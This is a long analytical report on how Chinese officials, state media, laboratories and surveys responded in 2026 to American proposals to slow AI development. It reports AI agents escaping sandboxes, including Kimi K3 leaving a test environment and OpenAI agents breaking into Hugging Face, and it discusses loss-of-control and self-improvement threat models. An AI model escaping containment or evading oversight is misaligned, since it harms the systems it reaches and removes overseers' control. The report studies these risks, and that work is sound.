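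Amodei argues in the essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If the best American model were eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, American companies could spend up to eight months on extra safety work. If they spent ten, a Chinese project that hadn't slowed down would be two months ahead. Once the companies had used up their eight months, they couldn't slow down again until their lead had grown.

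Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes the usual proposals for widening it. Two of them are stricter export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A third is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, even though the aim is to prepare for a slowdown. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. She suspects that many Americans will never feel far enough ahead, because they worry about China's supposed advantages in other areas as well as about its models.

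### State media and the foreign ministry

The *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, first reported the American warnings fairly neutrally. Its 10 September article, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026), said that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade but didn't consider the threat imminent. Some commercial media went further. On 11 September the technology site Huxiu republished a WeChat essay that compared humanity's prospects with those of Native Americans after the Europeans arrived. The essayist noted that Silicon Valley has a motive for presenting itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology, but he took the alarm seriously because it came from the people who build the models and the people who work on making them safe.

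The *Global Times* changed its tone on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay came out, with an editorial that called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook" for curbing Chinese AI and keeping China out of global governance. On 14 September, a *China Daily* editorial described a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

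The editorial writers had a point, because Amodei had openly made American pacing conditional on China staying behind. From Beijing, the offer looked like a slowdown that would last only while the Americans were ahead and that relied partly on denying China chips. But Amodei can want American companies to stay ahead and also fear what they are building. Neither accusation, as CNA reports it, addresses the researchers' claim that nobody may be able to control the next generations of AI. The *Global Times* even used that claim itself, arguing that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide.

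The two countries' arguments also reinforce each other. The American argument that Thompson reports depends on the belief that China won't slow down. Americans who read the *Global Times* will find support for that belief, and Chinese officials who read Amodei will find support for the editorial.

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Asked about the researchers' warnings the next day, he was milder. He said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to take the main role. The two answers are compatible if the ministry's objection is to Americans setting the terms.

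Guo promised to guard against loss of control the same week that President Trump called concern about AI a "global warming scam" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

In an essay on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes, influence operations and what he calls cognitive warfare. Cyberattacks came second, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. According to Thorbecke, he didn't mention human extinction. A security minister would probably worry about foreign attacks, so his essay may be weak evidence of what the rest of the government thinks.

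These officials had little room to welcome a slowdown, because Xi Jinping had already set the official position in July. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he compared AI to a legendary horse that can gallop a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. According to a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party journal, stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is reckless. This position allows a great deal of safety work, but a deliberate slowdown would conflict with Xi's call for speed.

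### Companies and researchers

As far as published coverage shows, no Chinese AI laboratory or leading Chinese researcher had publicly endorsed or rejected the July letter or Amodei's essay by the end of November 2026. State newspapers had called the plan a Cold War tactic, so a laboratory director who praised it would have been contradicting them. That doesn't explain why no director is on record denouncing the plan, which would have been safe. Perhaps the directors saw no benefit in joining an argument between American companies and Chinese editors.

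The closest thing to a company response came from Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes chips and AI models. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", he said, according to a Reuters report quoted by Thorbecke. He acknowledged the need to balance development and safety.

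Xu may well be right that companies at the frontier notice some dangers first. Developers whose model can't carry out a long cyberattack, for example, get little experience of stopping one. But Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment the month before Amodei's essay, so some of the risks were already visible in China. Xu's remark would also make a poor policy. If developers have to encounter a danger themselves before they recognize it, the warning comes too late, and Chinese developers could learn about some of these risks more easily by reading American incident reports. Huawei would also sell more chips if Chinese companies sped up.

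jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, suggests another reason for the calm. He has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who expects machines to equal people without far surpassing them will worry about jobs and misuse, as Chen Deli of DeepSeek did in Wuzhen, and less about losing control altogether. The companies do discuss the mechanism that could lead to superintelligence. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for instance, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

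Among the experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua came closest to the American concern, although he spoke before Amodei's essay appeared. In an interview with the *People's Daily* at the end of July, translated by Pekingnology, he divided the dangers of AI into misuse, loss of control and social disruption, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to press the "pause button".

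When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't answer directly. He said that AI might improve itself continuously without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become, and that this stage must be avoided. This is more specific than the general wish to go slowly that Zeng Yi had expressed in February, because it identifies what people must not build.

Xue praised the Chinese government throughout the interview and saw little reason to expect the United States to lead on this. He is a government adviser talking to a Party newspaper, so the praise was predictable. But he did not have to make the remarks about self-improvement, and he made them in Chinese to a domestic audience.

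Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. However, the experts who come to Concordia's meetings are probably more worried than their colleagues, and experts who agree about a risk may still disagree about who should slow down.

### Loss of control in three official frameworks

On 14 September, the day Guo complained of fearmongering, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of the state's AI Safety Governance Framework. All three versions cover loss of control, in increasingly definite language:

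| Version | Loss of control |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Nobody can rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. |
| September 2025 | AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A new principle is "trusted application, preventing loss of control". |
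| September 2026 | AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend". The question of whether this could exceed human control demands attention and vigilance. |

CNA describes the first two versions and Thorbecke the third. In 2024 the danger was a future possibility that nobody could rule out. The important change is that in 2026 the drafters thought they could already observe its first stage, though they still treated loss of control itself as an open question.

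In a self-accelerating trend, each advance shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to develop, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Ten generations would then arrive in about four and a half years instead of ten. If the pattern continued, all the generations after that would arrive within about another six months, which is an intelligence explosion in its purest form. In practice, chip shortages or slow experiments would probably interfere, but even a much weaker version of the trend would be hard for regulators, who need time to write and test their rules.

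Thorbecke sees the English edition of version 3.0 as a sign that Beijing was addressing Western readers. That may be true, and some of the wording may be diplomatic. But the loss-of-control scenario dates from 2024, so officials didn't invent it to answer Amodei. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website described the new principle of 2025 as a defence against risks to human survival and development, and referred to "AI breaking loose".

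The framework places few direct demands on developers. ETV Bharat describes version 3.0 as an updated classification of risks with recommendations on technical safeguards and governance. A policy on AI agents, which the internet regulator issued in May 2026 with the economic planning and industry ministries, sets more definite duties. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They must also guard against poisoned training data, manipulated algorithms and security holes. Users should be told what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final say. For example, if an agent offered to renegotiate a company's supply contracts, a manager would have to be able to see and refuse the new terms.

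The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk. CNA calls the policy "rules", while The Straits Times (2026), under the same headline, calls it "guidelines", so it is unclear how strict it is. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems. OpenAI agents did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

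China hasn't proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, the first of Amodei's three steps. Its standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and allow for outside researchers testing open models. The difference matters most for AI that improves itself, because an outside tester usually sees a finished model, while an evaluator inside the company could watch the experiments that produce the next one. Nobody has yet had to decide whether Chinese companies would let such an evaluator in, or whom the evaluator would report to.

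Beijing can delay the release of AI products, as it did in 2023, when several firms held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. The firms released them after the rules took effect that August. But they could keep training models in the meantime, and the American proposals concern the pace of development itself.

### *Qiushi* and the intelligence explosion

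On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article on the difficulties of governing AI globally, signed Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name. Most of the article makes familiar points. The author complains that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of the large models, that negotiations over global standards take years, and that certain countries use export controls to split the industry. The author also lists the dangers of deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and algorithms escalating a war by mistake.

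The author then says it is even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author adds that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that don't match what humans expect, and major risks that threaten human survival might even appear.

Translators disagree about 智能爆发. The usual Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, where 爆炸 means an explosion like a bomb's. Yu Huashen used that term in an August column on Sina Finance for the idea that automated researchers could compress ten years of progress into one. *Qiushi* used 爆发 instead, which can describe a volcanic eruption, an epidemic's outbreak or a boom in sales. Some Chinese readers therefore take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", meaning that AI gets much better quickly, but not necessarily by improving itself.

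The context somewhat favours the stronger reading, because earlier in the article the author says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution and that older evaluation methods can't predict how capable they will become. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because both translations connect fast-improving AI to goals that people didn't choose, and those goals to human survival.

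According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That makes it harder to argue that only academics in China worry about extinction. Others in China had used comparable words earlier, so Sheehan's claim is only about outlets this authoritative.

Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy. This seems right for now. The warning takes up a single sentence, and the quotations from Xi call for safe and controllable AI without mentioning extinction. The article never asks anyone to slow down. It recommends giving companies reasonable space to experiment, setting safety red lines, and managing risks at the same speed as innovation, which sounds much like Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule.

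In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website had also published a commentary on AI risk, signed Zhong Yan. The writer explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth into them. The writer quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a complete loss of control, as well as the doubts of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and concluded that more and more people consider the risk real, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was definitely not the answer. The November article added human survival to this argument and reached the same conclusion.

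Articles in the Party press also disagree with one another. In June the same website carried an article from *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party journal, in which Yang Jianlei argued that AI is a tool, not "digital life" or an independent mind. Yang counted panic about machines replacing people among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic mistakes. An editor could quote the Party press against the idea of dangerous superintelligence by citing Yang, or in support of it by citing Qing Yuan.

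The weakest part of the *Qiushi* article is its plan for cooperation. Because rivals don't trust each other, the article proposes that they begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a normal way to build trust and may work, but a joint flood-warning system would teach the two governments very little about how to check each other's most advanced models. If frontier models are already escaping their constraints, as the article claims, the plan leaves the most dangerous problem until last.

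### What Trump and Xi agreed

AI was a major subject at two meetings between Trump and Xi that autumn. The first took place in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November.

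The dialogue's name is misleading. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and his administration now uses SI for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. So the dialogue covers ordinary AI, and its name isn't evidence that either government expects machines far more capable than people. The term 通用人工智能 in Chinese documents is similarly ambiguous for foreign readers.

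The incident channel could be useful if, for example, agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing needed to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and the fact sheet gave no starting date. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that it was also unclear what kinds of incident the channel would cover and what information each country would share. Thorbecke adds that American officials tried a crisis line during the spy-balloon dispute of 2023 and the Chinese declined the call.

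Trump gave his position on a slowdown before the summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Neither leader proposed limiting how fast companies may train more capable models.

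They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two different ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". A system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but might well be allowed under the second. Either version would extend the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

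*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said the two countries would have "joint guardrails" and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations". This was a real change from Trump's position in September, though he rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a shorter Chinese account from Xinhua, the state news agency, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

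Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, the day the *Qiushi* article came out, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that America had to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he blamed Chinese models for any AI-based attack, which overlooks the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face staff had used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to investigate that break-in because the more restricted American models were less useful.

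Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military agreement would work. It was also unclear whether the exchange promised by November had been a separate meeting of officials or the conversation in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

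## What surveys show about Chinese opinion on AI risk

A survey of Chinese AI researchers could show whether the scientists who publicly warn about AI are typical of their colleagues. The best-known surveys covered other groups, such as students, the general public, or researchers who went to university in Asia and may now work anywhere.

### Students at two universities

In an article in *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) report a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 510 at one and 518 at the other, though the article is inconsistent about which was which. The survey ran from 18 to 20 April 2024 on the "Treehole" platforms, online forums that only current students of each university can enter. Participants received a random payment of between 3 and 20 yuan (at most about $2.80) through their WeChat accounts, which also prevented them from answering twice. About 60 per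 cent of the participants were men, which matches the researchers' estimate for the two universities.

This method is good at keeping out strangers and bots, but it doesn't produce a random sample of students. Students who found AI boring or never opened Treehole were less likely to take part.

Corvino and Li took many of their questions from American polls, so the answers can be compared, at least roughly:

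| Subject | Students in Beijing | American adults in earlier polls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agreed, 7% disagreed | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 55–82% for, depending on the question |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% worried | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely |
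| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% expected it | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| AI's effects on their own daily lives | 49% in the less worried groups | 72% worried little or not at all |

The students were clearly more hopeful than the Americans and less afraid of extinction. But they were also more worried about their own daily lives, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were simply relaxed about AI. Their enthusiasm for regulation is striking too, because people in other countries who are optimistic about AI tend to want less of it. (The article's own summary misprints this result as 31 per cent.)

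The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them almost the same question, so the result may not reflect a distinctively Chinese lack of concern. A low ranking also doesn't necessarily mean a low estimate of the risk, since someone could give AI a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still rank it last if they feared the other causes more.

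The students also answered a question about which AI risk concerned them most. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, with 27 per cent of first choices, and existential risk came second. So although the students considered AI an unlikely cause of extinction compared with other causes, a fair number worried about extinction more than any other AI risk.

Corvino and Li asked students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61 per cent disagreed and 26 per cent agreed. Most of those who disagreed probably thought that cooperation was necessary for safety. But students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

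Political limits on speech may have affected some answers, since the students had given their WeChat IDs and the Chinese government favours both regulation and cooperation. Corvino and Li acknowledge this, but point out that regulation is also popular in America, where people can oppose it without fearing the state. The answer on surveillance is also somewhat reassuring, because a student anxious to please the authorities would be unlikely to name surveillance as AI's greatest danger.

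More importantly, the comparison is between students at two elite universities and American adults of all ages and levels of education, so part of the gap could come from age or schooling. A survey of students at Stanford and MIT would have been a better match. Most of the American polls were also about a year older, and some used different wording. YouGov, for example, asked how likely AI was to end the human race, while the Beijing survey asked how worried people were.

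The students surveyed in April 2024 also weren't AI researchers. Some may well go on to run laboratories or ministries, but most had probably never trained a large model. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students and were less likely to think that it would surpass humans. The survey took place nine months before DeepSeek's breakthrough and more than two years before Kimi K3 got out of its sandbox. Students who have since watched AI agents do their coursework may have changed their minds in either direction.

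### Why the Chinese public is more hopeful

The optimism extends beyond elite students. In a 2022 Ipsos survey that Corvino and Li cite, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed. In a later comparison by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 per cent of respondents in China and 35 per cent in the United States thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

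Corvino and Li note that Chinese opinion resembles that in developing countries, where people tend to see AI more positively. Some observers there regard Western talk of doom as a preoccupation of rich countries, or even as an attempt to hold poorer ones back. The *Global Times* made a similar accusation against Dario Amodei in 2026. A simpler explanation is that many people in China have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived, so they expect AI to be good for them too. The state's enthusiasm for AI probably adds to this optimism, and people who disagree may be reluctant to tell a pollster. These explanations could all be partly true, and the survey percentages aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

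People can believe that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still think the risks are enormous. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 68 per cent of the AI researchers who responded considered good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A poll that asks only whether the benefits outweigh the risks would count all of them as hopeful. So although the KPMG figures are a good guide to the public mood, they are a poor guide to how many people in China fear a catastrophe.

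### Researchers who studied in Asia

That 2023 survey belongs to a series by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asks people who publish at leading AI conferences what they expect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the first survey, held in 2016. About one in five of the researchers contacted responded, 352 in all. They were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone the paper calls high-level machine intelligence.

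The typical forecast varied widely by where respondents had gone to university. Those who had studied in Asia gave even odds of such machines within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America gave even odds within 74 years. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. After adjusting for gender, seniority, citations and the wording of the question, the North American forecasts were still nearly three times as long as the Asian ones.

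In 2016 the Chinese respondents' forecast was 2044 and the American respondents' was 2092, which counts against the view that Chinese researchers naturally foresee a longer process than Americans do. In 2015 Huang Tiejun had given almost exactly the same date for AGI as the Chinese respondents, so he may have been quite typical, at least on timing.

Regional differences varied by job. Respondents from Asia expected machines to be able to replace shop assistants in 10 years, compared with 20 for North Americans, but the two groups agreed closely about truck drivers. The forecast that matters most for an intelligence explosion is when machines will be able to replace AI researchers. Respondents from Asia expected this in 109 years, later than Europeans (80) but earlier than North Americans (124).

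Some of these forecasts are also impossible if taken literally. Asian respondents' forecast for automating all human jobs was 104 years, five years sooner than their forecast for AI research, which is one of those jobs. Respondents were evidently guessing, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Differences of a few years therefore mean very little, but a gap of more than 40 years is harder to dismiss.

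Later surveys also found that researchers educated in Asia expected advanced AI sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49 per cent shorter than those with first degrees from North America. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, those educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than all the others. The gap has probably shrunk since 2016, though the comparison group isn't the same. The 11-year gap is also smaller than the effect of question wording in the same survey. Respondents who named a year for a given probability gave a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year gave the same chance within 34.

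Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent among people educated in Asia and 5 per cent among those educated in North America or Europe. This is the best survey evidence that concern about catastrophe isn't limited to the West. It shouldn't carry too much weight, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the regional difference didn't appear in a more general question about the long-run effects of advanced AI. There, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent for every region, and respondents from Asia were slightly more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome a 15 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent among North Americans.

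"Asia" is also a poor proxy for China, since it includes India, Japan and South Korea. The surveys classify researchers by where they took their first degree, so someone who studied in Beijing counts as Asian even after 20 years of working in California, and a Tsinghua professor who first studied in the United States counts as North American. People who publish only in Chinese, or whose companies keep their work secret, don't appear. The surveys therefore show how forecasts vary with where researchers first studied, which may have little to do with opinion inside Chinese laboratories.

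AI Impacts published a fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The forecast year for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 5 to 10 per cent. These figures combine researchers from every region, so they don't show whether the gap between Asia and North America has lasted. Only 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

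### A survey from Beijing, and a shortage of newer ones

In 2023, the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs in Beijing, surveyed people whom Corvino and Li describe as young and middle-aged students and scholars in fields related to AI. Of these, 76 per cent thought humans could build "strong AI", a term that covered everything from AGI to superintelligence. Most of them didn't expect it before 2050.

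This supports the idea of a long process better than the AI Impacts surveys do. Corvino and Li add that around 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120. That would make the statement about 2050 pointless, so one of the figures may be misreported. Differences between the groups surveyed could explain part of the disagreement with AI Impacts, since researchers who publish at international conferences may be closer to the fastest progress than students and scholars in general. Participants who took "strong AI" to mean superintelligence would also choose a later date.

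Zeng's center also asked a Chinese sample about the pause he had supported in the 2023 open letter. Only 27 per cent wanted to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6 per cent wanted a pause in all research on large models. But 91 per cent shared his support for binding rules, favoring a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

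*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent expert study, provides little evidence about Chinese opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. Of its 272 participants, 211 gave a region, including 17 in Asia and 91 in North America. Even if all 17 had been Chinese, one person changing their mind would have moved the Chinese result by about six percentage points. The organisers also recruited people who already worked on AI risk, so a larger Asian group still wouldn't have shown what ordinary AI researchers think.

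None of these surveys used a representative sample of AI researchers working in China, and none covers their views since the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. It is still unclear whether the alarm that WIRED found in Beijing in June 2026 is common there.

### Comparing what experts say in public

Without such a survey, people who want to compare the two countries often collect quotations. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, did this more openly than most. They searched for 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") and used the results to find further terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics and others likely to advise the government. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, concentrating on policymakers and testimony to bodies such as Congress.

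A study comparing China and the United States found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. In China, Zhang Yaqin compared AI to nuclear technology and said that, given the choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems that felt a need to defend their "right to survive" could turn against people and cause a disaster. A 2024 Chinese technical standard called for companies to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Its rules on political content had no American counterpart in the study.

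Like WIRED's interviews, these quotations can't show how common the worry is, because Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They say they weren't trying to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. If China had 10,000 senior AI researchers and 2 per cent of them had publicly warned about extinction, there would be 200 people to quote. If 40 per cent had, there would be 4,000. Either number is more than enough for a paper with a dozen quotations, so readers couldn't tell which was true. Someone could just as easily fill a paper with quotations from experts in either country who dismiss the danger.

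The study's 12 quotations from China also come from few sources. Four are from one government initiative, three are from the 2024 standard, and one is from the 2021 paper on AGI that Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun co-wrote. The other four are from Zhang Yaqin, Fang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Bo, and the references for all four lead to a single website that collects Chinese views on AI. The study was therefore likely to miss anyone the website's editors left out.

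MIRI published a newer collection in April 2026, with the same limitation. Among others, it cites Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who argued in 2025 that the United States and China should build trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Her statement is evidence that one more expert is worried, but it doesn't show how many experts aren't.

Such collections are more useful for showing what advice the government may hear. Wasil and Durgin chose people the government was likely to listen to, and an unusual opinion can matter a great deal if the person who holds it briefs the State Council.

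## Chinese and American laboratories compared

Quotations are more useful for comparing laboratories than for counting worried researchers, because there are few laboratories and their leaders speak for them. Comparing laboratories also avoids treating a whole country as one actor. According to ChinaTalk, Yao Shunyu, who has worked at OpenAI and Tencent, said in January 2026 that American laboratories may differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. He thought the same was true of Chinese laboratories.

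### What their leaders have said

Yao was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. At the same event, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, answered worries about AI by quoting a conversation with his company's chatbot. He quoted the argument that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people can't allow fear to halt progress. This is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't show how large Yang thinks the risk is.

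Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has been the most explicit about where AI is heading. Johnson quotes him calling AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said more about the danger. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that in November 2026 Tang described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight.

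It is less clear when Tang expects AGI. A heading in OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a Korean account of his July letter to staff, puts AGI two years away. But the research plan he announced in the letter also runs for two years, so he may not have meant the figure as a forecast.

The American leaders made their starkest statement in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign, but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", that it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

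Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of reports from China's main AI conference, that Hassabis has since proposed a self-regulatory organisation for the American industry. Table entries without a person's name record what the company did or announced.

| Laboratory | Could AI escape control or end humanity? | When will very capable AI come? | Who should act? | Should developers release weights? |
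| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 2026, Liang Wenfeng and co-authors: the behaviour of agents is "untrustworthy" | November 2025, Chen Deli: AI could take over the rest of people's work in 10 to 20 years | November 2025, Chen: technology companies, as society's "defender" | July 2026: intends to stay open-weight |
| Z.ai | November 2026, Tang: self-improvement creates new risks for human oversight | July 2026, Tang: AGI is the next stage | July 2026, Tang: many people, through sharing and oversight | July 2026, Tang: yes, as widely as possible |
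| Moonshot | January 2026, Yang: fear must not halt progress | | | 2026: published Kimi K3's weights |
| Alibaba | | 2025, Wu: AGI is certain | | January 2026, Lin Junyang: openness helps people who have few chips |
| Tencent | | January 2026, Yao: self-learning has begun, as a gradual change | | 2025: published Hunyuan-A13B's weights |
| Anthropic | May 2023, Amodei: extinction is a global priority | January 2026, Amodei: most of a software engineer's work within 6 to 12 months | September 2026, Amodei: outside evaluators, companies together, then countries | 2026: warns of cyber risks from open weights |
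| OpenAI | May 2023, Altman: extinction is a global priority | 2026: aims for AI that builds its own next generation by 2028 | September 2026, Altman: backs moderating the pace | August 2025: published the weights of two smaller models |
| Google DeepMind | May 2023, Hassabis: extinction is a global priority | March 2025, Hassabis: AGI in five to ten years | 2026, Hassabis: a self-regulatory organisation | 2025: published Gemma 3's weights |
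| Meta | July 2025, Zuckerberg: superintelligence raises new safety concerns | July 2025, Zuckerberg: superintelligence is "now in sight" | September 2026, Zuckerberg: an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary | July 2025, Zuckerberg: some, with care |

An empty cell means only that no statement was found. The DeepSeek entry on control is also weak, because an "untrustworthy" agent needn't be out of control.

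The laboratories don't divide neatly by country on timing. Chen's forecast is slower than Hassabis's, but Wu treats AGI as settled. They differ most clearly by country on who should act. All four American companies have taken a position on this, though Zuckerberg's is partly a refusal, while no statement could be found from three of the five Chinese companies.

### Chinese promises and tests

A published rule shows what a company has promised, and an action shows what it did at least once. A speech requires almost nothing of a company. Treating the three as equal evidence makes American companies look more careful than they are, because they give more speeches, and it can hide the few actions Chinese companies have taken.

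Chinese companies have made their main safety promises through the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body run from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent, signed its safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data, explain more about how their models work and research the safety of advanced systems. The commitments are voluntary and set no capability level at which a company must stop. A company that ran one weak test before each release could reasonably claim to have complied.

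Chinese developers publish safety test results inconsistently. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in a *Nature* paper in September 2025, eight months after the model's public release. In *Virtual Fireside*, a conversation between Grace and Graylin, two analysts of Chinese AI, Graylin says that only half of the leading Chinese developers published safety results on release. He adds that government evaluations found Chinese models much more willing to answer sensitive questions about biology. Graylin wants closer cooperation with China and blames part of the gap on American export controls, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

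People at the laboratories told him at the July conference that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Graylin and colleagues report that these laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance and give little priority to loss of control, though some safety institutes are paying it more attention.

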